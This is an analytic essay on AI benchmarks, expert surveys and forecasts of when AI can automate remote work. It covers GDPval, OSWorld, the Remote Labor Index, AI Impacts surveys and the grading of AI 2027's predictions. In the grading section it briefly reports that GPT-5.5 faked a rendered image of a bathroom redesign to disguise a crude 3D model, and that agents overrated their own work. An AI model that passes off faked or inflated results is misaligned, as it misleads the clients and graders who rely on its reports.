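*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of tasks based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and experts in each field judge the results. In 2025 the best models' work was approaching the experts' work in quality, and performance was improving roughly linearly over time.

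Model developers now often quote GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis rates AI models against each other. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* reports that Fable 5 scored 1,932 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,769 in June 2026. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means Fable 5 would beat GPT-5.5 in about 72% of comparisons. The ratings don't show how often either model would beat a human expert.

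OSWorld tests whether AI can operate a computer. Its 369 tasks use ordinary applications, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) explains that a script checks the files and settings at the end of each one. The tasks never vary, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with them. R&D World (2026) reports that in June 2026 the best models scored about 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version. Researchers released a successor with longer tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), that month. In September, OpenAI announced a new record in computer use in *GPT-6 Astra*.

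Three models took all three tests in mid-2026:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | GDPval-AA rating | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 1,932 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 1,890 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 1,769 | 6.3% |

The tests rank the models in the same order but give very different impressions of how close AI is to doing remote work. Fable 5 was barely better than Opus 4.8 at using a computer but completed almost twice as many freelance projects.

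### Why the scores differ

A freelance project contains many small tasks, and a client may reject all of it because of one bad part. Single benchmarks show the same effect. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests long professional workflows, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, averages 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* is stricter, giving AI 50 professional tax assignments and requiring 95% of the available points to pass. The best model passes 10.8% of attempts. *DAYJOB* is the closest test so far of the tax job that Patel considers an even bet for 2028.

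The freelance projects come with all the information needed to complete them, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI did better on GDPval when it had more context. A manager's instructions are often less complete, so an employee has to notice what is missing and ask for it. GPT-6 Astra is close to the top of the Remote Labor Index, but it scores 65% on Scale Labs' separate test of this skill, compared with 80% for the best model.

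Many freelance projects also require AI to judge its own work by sight or sound. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often could not check and correct their work in architecture, game development and web development. They describe GDPval's tasks as closer to writing, web searches and administration, where models were stronger.

Scores can also depend on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human grades of older AI models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human graders gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, which AI still did poorly. The AI judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing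 them than for estimating how much work they can do.

### Reliability over a long job

Most benchmarks measure how often AI succeeds at a task, but an employer also needs to know how often it will complete a long series of tasks. Suppose a job has 20 tasks, the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

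This assumes that the AI never corrects a mistake. Now suppose it checks every step, notices a share c of its mistakes and tries those steps once more, again with a 95% chance of success. The chance of getting a step right becomes:

0.95 + 0.05 × c × 0.95

| Share of mistakes noticed | Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
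| Half | 97.4% | 59% | 7% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% | 30% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 91% | 61% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% | 78% |

An AI that detects 80% of its mistakes is therefore more than twice as likely to finish the 20-step job, although it is no better at each step. This may be one reason a second AI reviewing the work improved results on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work.

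Checking helps less when the same weakness causes both the mistake and the failure to notice it. An agent that misunderstands the brief will probably approve work based on that misunderstanding. A second attempt is then likely to fail in the same way, so the table is too favourable.

The calculation also assumes that longer jobs are harder for AI. If every hour of work carried the same risk of a mistake that ruined the project, an AI that completed 40% of ten-hour projects would complete only 16% of twenty-hour ones. But the Center for AI Safety found that AI did about as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, or even slightly better. It could produce digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or playtest a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

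Success on these projects therefore seems to depend less on their length than on whether they require something AI can't do. The time horizons METR measures on software tasks can't simply be applied to other remote work.

### Erdil's case for later dates

Ege Erdil gave the latest date for remote jobs in the 2023 dialogue and expected missing abilities to hold AI back for a long time. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, or roughly 2045. Erdil noted that most people would still find this aggressive. The economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century.

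Erdil's argument rests partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often struggle with things people find easy, such as seeing and moving, while doing well at things people find hard, such as chess. Erdil expected this to become a serious obstacle once companies tried to use AI agents widely. An agent that writes excellent code may still fail at a job because it can't follow what is happening on a screen. People hardly notice such abilities in themselves, so they easily leave them out when estimating how close AI is to doing a job.

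Erdil also saw no trend in computing power or the economy that implied AI would automate everything within two or three years. AI may need much more computing power to gain the abilities it lacks, and how long that takes depends on progress in algorithms. Suppose, for example, that remote work requires two more abilities, each of which appears only after a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, as in Kwa's model, and algorithms don't improve, AI will need more than 14 years to gain both. If algorithms also become five times as efficient each year, it will need a little over five years.

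Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the wait further. Erdil doubts that AI will speed up its own development as much as Kokotajlo expects, and this is probably their most important disagreement.

Erdil's colleague Matthew Barnett argued for earlier dates in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a debate from March 2025, and said the two of them were at opposite ends of the range of opinion at Epoch AI. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median forecast for US economic growth of more than 5% a year as 2055 to 2060, at least a decade after the date for remote work.

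### Replies, and what the results of 2026 add

One reply is that a list of things AI can't do is a poor basis for a forecast. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who assumed in 2013 that computers could take over a job only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Their prediction failed when later methods let AI learn from data instead. The essay argues for reasoning from basic quantities, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil did in 1999 when he estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in computer chips, and concluded that AI would reach human level in 2029.

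This reply weakens any forecast that treats today's failures as permanent, but Erdil's argument requires only that some of them last. The 2026 results from the Remote Labor Index are more informative, because the index includes a lot of visual work and professional software, where Moravec's paradox should hold AI back. Within about a year, AI went from completing one project in forty to two in five. Such an obstacle may still exist, but AI improved on these projects much faster than a 20-year median would suggest.

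Progress also seems broad. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 of experienced workers' evaluations of how well AI did on over 6,000 work tasks. They found that AI mostly improved gradually on many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. This is evidence against the idea that each missing ability needs its own breakthrough. But all the tasks were text-based and chosen because a language model could attempt them, so the study provides little evidence about abilities AI lacks altogether.

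Erdil's argument is stronger on the gap between benchmarks and whole jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark in February. Brand and Burnham expected AI to become more useful as its scores rose, but thought the tasks were too clearly defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do entire digital professions.

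Epoch AI has since tested AI on its own employees' regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. AI has to find the relevant background and the tools it needs, and the organisation judges the results as it would a person's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee.

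The result suggests that in November 2026 AI could not yet serve as a drop-in remote worker at Epoch AI, even in the weak sense of filling one remote post. But one research organisation is a small sample, and its work may be harder than that of an ordinary remote post. None of these tests lasts long enough to show whether AI improves on the job, an ability Patel considers essential.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about Erdil's argument on computing power, because newer models differ in training compute, algorithms and budget per project, and the scores don't separate the effects of these differences. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more relevant because it considered training compute separately.

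### Why slow adoption does not settle the question

Companies' staffing has so far changed much less than AI benchmark scores. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, describes an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI, but executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years.

The survey is much weaker evidence against a forecast of what AI will be able to do. For most of those three years, the best AI would probably have failed at more than 95% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so employment would have changed little whether AI was two or twenty years from doing all remote work.

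*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) estimated US companies' exposure to AI agents from how their share prices moved with agent use. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, and the difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. But employers may cut postings because they expect AI to improve, or keep hiring after it becomes able to do the work. Testing a forecast of AI capability therefore requires giving AI the work and judging the result.

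## What large surveys of experts find

The named forecasters are a small group, and many of them comment on one another's work. Surveys gather the opinions of hundreds or thousands of other researchers. The best-known survey dates for human-level AI are 2047 and 2050, more than a decade later than most of the dates the named forecasters gave in 2026. However, a small change in a survey question can move the date by decades.

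### The AI Impacts survey of October 2023

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project first tested the survey on one group with payment and one without, then offered everyone $50. Of 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

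In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers to two questions about human-level AI. One question, put to 1,714 researchers, was when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. The other, put to a separate group of 774, was when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were asked to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

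| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in just over a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also surveyed researchers from four more venues in 2023, but their opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original venues.

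The gap of nearly 70 years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. The occupations milestone is, if anything, easier to meet, because it only requires that someone could build the machines. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the two groups similar.

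Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They note that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Before giving a general date, the group asked about occupations also had to estimate when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may have made full automation seem further away.

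### How the answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The others gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 50 years for occupations). AI Impacts turns each set of three points into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to:

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

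Here t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. Suppose a researcher answers 5, 20 and 50 years, the median answers about tasks. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits well, with a 10% chance after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

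Adamczewski (2024) examined how much these steps affect the result in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even so, more flexible curves hardly changed the overall dates.

The method of averaging matters more. AI Impacts can't usefully average the years, because a few people gave numbers so large that the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this but can produce a figure that represents few respondents. For 2100, many gave full automation a chance close to zero and many others a chance close to 100%, so an average of 50% in the early 22nd century mostly reflects a split between these two groups. The group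 near zero also keeps the average from reaching 80% until 2843 in Adamczewski's recalculation.

Adamczewski's own version takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and combines the answers on tasks and occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and recommends quoting a range of dates. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

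### How much the wording matters

The effect of the question's wording is clearest in the raw answers. In the table below, the first column of figures comes from people asked for a date, and the other two come from people asked for a probability.

| Milestone | Median wait for a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years | Median chance within 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
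| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

If both halves of the tasks group held the same views, the second half should have given about a 50% chance within 20 years. They gave 30%, and reached 50% only at 40 years. After fitting and averaging the answers, Grace and colleagues found a wait of 17 years for one half and 34 for the other, or 2040 and 2057. Reversing the question thus changed the date by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" had an even larger effect, cutting the median chance within 20 years from 30% to 2%.

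AI Impacts also asked about 39 specific tasks, and the forecast dates for these were much earlier. The combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do each of 33 of them within ten years, including folding laundry and writing a song that passes for a new one by a famous singer. For building a payment-processing website from scratch, it gave at least a 50% chance by 2028.

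In another question, researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they began working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years until human level, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation from the direct questions. A reader who knows only one of these figures could easily mistake it for the general view among AI researchers.

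AI Impacts ran its next survey, of 1,580 researchers, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI also published a solution, found by AI and checked by computer, to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

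### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see who changes their mind and whose forecasts come true. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 with more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to represent the US population.

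The Forecasting Research Institute collected answers for Wave 8 of its panel survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The panel also forecast the time horizon at which AI succeeds 80% of the time on METR's software tasks. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

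| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

The experts' two answers imply that progress will slow sharply. To grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, the horizon must double about every seven months, which was the long-run trend. Growing from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, so if the horizon reaches 8 hours in 2030, each doubling takes between two and a half and a little over three years. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling time of 10 to 20 months after 2026. Medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's view, but rounding can't explain a slowdown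 as large as the experts' answers imply. In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week at 50% success. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for METR's curve, that would already mean about eight hours at 80%.

Panellists' expectations of AI had risen only slightly over the previous nine months. The institute uses a ten-point scale of technologies on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Panellists estimate how likely AI is to reach each level by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of these repeat respondents stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

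### When a percentage is not a probability

Some of the panel's questions are about what other panellists will think, which makes the answers easy to misread. In an early wave, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every human software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. Panellists predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would occur.

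*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out a difference between the survey's question and its report. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Readers cannot work out a panellist's probabilities just from the share of the panel that panellist expects to choose rapid progress. Suppose Clara is certain that exactly 23% will choose it, while David sees a 23% chance that everybody will and a 77% chance that nobody will. If David reports the average share he expects, both answer 23%. But Clara sees no chance that a majority will choose rapid progress, while David sees a 23% chance.

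Critics also objected that the scenario closest to reality may still match it poorly. A panellist could choose the rapid scenario in 2030 because AI has surpassed software engineers, even if it has not cured any diseases. The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote its report and public summary. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

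The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the first mistake, because panellists gave a probability. But they gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could happen later than AGI itself. Checking whether AI meets the definition in every occupation would be hard, so a panellist who expects AI to meet it in 2040 might reasonably expect colleagues to go on arguing about some occupations for several years afterwards. The institute has not measured how much time panellists allowed for this.

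### Whether automated research would triple the pace

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level give little information about what happens once AI can do AI research. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR published a pilot survey on that question with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting.

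They estimated the chance that AI would progress at least three times as fast as before during some two-year period ending before 2029. METR measured progress by effective compute, which had to increase at least as much in those two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If AI progressed at the earlier rate in 2027, it would have to progress five times as fast in 2028.

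The AI experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups also gave probabilities for cases in which AI had first reached some level of research ability:

- If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.
- If AI outperformed people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take a day or less, neither group changed its forecast much. Many already expected this by 2027.
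- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate when they assumed that an AI could complete month-long projects, which supports METR's view that long tasks are a useful sign of automated research. Still, both groups thought that even such an AI would probably not triple the pace before 2029. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses the pilot and gives as one reason for doubt that researchers often need a long time to tell whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

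The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

Only 18 people took part, so replacing a few of them could have changed these medians considerably. METR chose the experts partly for their interest in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. METR called the results suggestive and warned that some participants seemed to have understood the central concepts differently.

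AI Impacts had asked AI researchers a broader version of the question in 2023. The survey described the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely. Other respondents estimated how likely AI was to become vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and within thirty years, of being able to do every task. Their median estimates were 10% and 60% respectively.

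### Why the surveys give later dates

Much of the gap between the 2023 survey and today's forecasts is due to the survey's age. It is fairer to compare the survey with a dialogue from the same year, in which Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil estimated how long it would take for AI to be able to replace nearly all remote workers. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively. The AI Impacts respondents who were asked for a date in the same way gave 17 years for AI to be able to do every task, including physical ones such as surgery. Their answer was closer to Cotra's than Kokotajlo's or Erdil's was.

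Old survey answers also continue to be cited. The journal article on the 2023 survey appeared in October 2025. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated 2047 as the latest result from a large survey. It compared that date with prediction markets and models based on computing power, which pointed to the 2030s. The results of the next AI Impacts survey were almost two years old when they were published.

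The survey's age does not explain the later dates in Wave 8, however. Greenblatt's forecasts from April 2026 put the median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI at around 2034. The panel's experts answered within weeks of those forecasts and gave 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century.

Differences in definition probably explain a few of those 16 years. The panel's AGI must be on sale and cover every non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies, whereas Greenblatt's milestone is reached as soon as the AI exists. But Greenblatt's AI must match top experts, while the panel's only has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile. Definitions matter more for the AI Impacts surveys, because machines that do every job need capable robots as well as capable software.

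The mix of respondents could bias the dates in either direction. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. If those researchers also expect slower progress, their absence makes the published dates too early, so it can't explain why the dates are late. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, although authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

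Evidence is mixed on whether researchers at AI companies expect faster progress than others do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that automated research would lead to explosive growth. In the first three waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, by contrast, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. The groups' forecasts differed significantly in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, compared with the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce. But only 20 of the panel's industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so a difference between those companies' staff and everyone else could have gone unnoticed.

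*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference between Anthropic staff and US workers in what they expect of AI in their own jobs. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of what they do now. Staff also reported larger benefits already, with 59% saying AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Staff may expect more because they have seen more, or they may have joined Anthropic because they already expected rapid progress. People who forecast AI for a living may also have chosen their work for that reason, since someone who expected human-level AI in 2090 would have less reason to choose it.

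The most important reason for the Wave 8 gap is probably how much attention forecasters have given the subject. Most survey respondents are experts in a field of research, not in forecasting, and they answer many questions in one sitting. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt have spent years on this one subject and publish their reasoning for others to criticize. In the AI Impacts surveys, the wording of questions affected the answers, as one would expect if many respondents had no settled forecast and made one up on the spot. The Wave 8 experts expected the time horizon to follow its trend until December and then grow about a quarter as fast, although METR's data showed no such slowdown. Some may have had good reasons to expect one, such as limits on computing power. But the panel's date of 2050 should be read with the knowledge that the same experts expected AI to need until about 2030 to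 do a day's software work reliably.

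## How past forecasts have turned out and how to judge a new one

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from several groups with about 18 months of AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and not by much. In Todd's view, a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

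### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Most of the forecasts in the table come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd; most others expected less) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd; well above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
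| Time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

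FrontierMath consists of extremely hard maths problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems. Todd expected more of AI than most panellists, but he still underestimated its progress in maths. He thought AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI came within three points of that in 2026. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October.

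Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by December 2027, because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread benchmark scores. When a score is low and growing exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a two-point gain can signal much larger gains to come. In January 2026, Cotra made a mistake similar to Todd's first one by starting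 from the long-run trend in time horizons.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

Epoch AI scored the forecasts of a different group, 421 people who had answered an AI Digest survey about what would happen in 2025. The AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

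| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
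| Americans who consider technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

This group's FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right. It had some help from OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the starting score to 24% while the survey was open. But the panel that Todd joined also knew about o3, and most of its members expected a score below 32% a year later. So some groups of forecasters underestimated AI on some measures, and a survey's results depend heavily on whom it recruits.

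Even these enthusiasts expected only about half of the revenue the companies earned. Epoch AI considered whether the survey had misled them, since its starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought that total to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

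### How events compare with AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might develop, so readers can check how far along that path the world is. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) expresses the comparison as a pace. For example, if a change takes eight months instead of the scenario's six, the pace is 75%.

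Events moved at an estimated 65% of the scenario's pace overall, with large differences between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score rose only to 74.5%. Progress on the time horizon was at 104% of the expected pace if measured against a typical run of the project's model at the scenario's speed, or 66% if measured against the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

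The result also depended on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and got 58% to 66%, but the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

By August, with more data and without some of the oldest predictions, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the project chose. The project later conceded that it should perhaps have left this measure out, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace. The scenario's description of mid-2026 was also wrong about China, whose government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects.

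Kokotajlo used the pace to adjust his forecast. The project's dates imply that the scenario reaches an Automated Coder about 20 months after it begins in April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 27 months, until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 33 months, until early 2028.

Such a calculation assumes a constant pace, but the pace changed. In August, AI's speed-up of AI research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures were. In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues put this speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They had not expected the change, which came mostly from better evidence about one company. They also grade their own scenario and make choices such as which predictions to drop.

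### Limits of the track record

These results concern benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and a forecaster who predicts those well can still be bad at predicting how much work AI automates. None of the results tests a forecast of the tenfold labour milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher or a drop-in remote worker.

Epoch AI's data suggest that this worry is more than theoretical. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, which could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results also can't settle disagreements about what high scores mean. Epoch AI points out that people can disagree about this even when they agree about benchmarks, and considers it a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

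The forecasts also share a single period in which AI progressed quickly. Someone who simply answered "faster than you think" to every question would have done well on most of them. A standard formula from statistics shows how little such questions add to each other. If a forecaster's errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions reveal as much about the forecaster's average error as this number of independent ones:

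n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between questions is 0.5, ten questions provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as 1.98. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but if it is anywhere near that high, Todd's and Epoch AI's results amount to a few independent observations rather than dozens.

This also limits the case against superforecasters, who underestimated progress during one fast period. If progress had returned to its older trend in 2025, as they had some reason to expect, they might have been the most accurate forecasters.

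### Establishing what a new forecast predicts

Anyone judging a new forecast should first establish which event it predicts and who could confirm that it has happened. Redwood Research considered full automation of AI research the clearest test of Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, because staff at AI companies could judge it fairly easily. It would take longer to establish whether AI can do most remote jobs.

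An independent assessor can help, but only as far as its terms of access allow. METR let Anthropic redact its report but kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know how much they can't check, but they still have to take METR's word for the result.

Some forecasts are hard to score because the measure they rely on is withdrawn, or because its results are incomplete or later corrected. The AI Digest had asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that AI could manipulate people, but OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025. Epoch AI had to settle the RE-Bench question with one model's results on five of the seven problems, and it corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant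 to AI research are getting harder to measure, so more such problems are likely. A forecast that depends on one benchmark should include a replacement measure in case that benchmark becomes unusable.

The next step is to find the latest version of the forecast. The AI Futures Project replaced its August forecasts in less than three months, and Greenblatt changed his first forecast of the tenfold labour milestone within the same discussion thread. The newest version is the right one for planning, but scoring should count each version from the day it appeared, because otherwise forecasters could improve their record by changing their forecasts just before the deadline.

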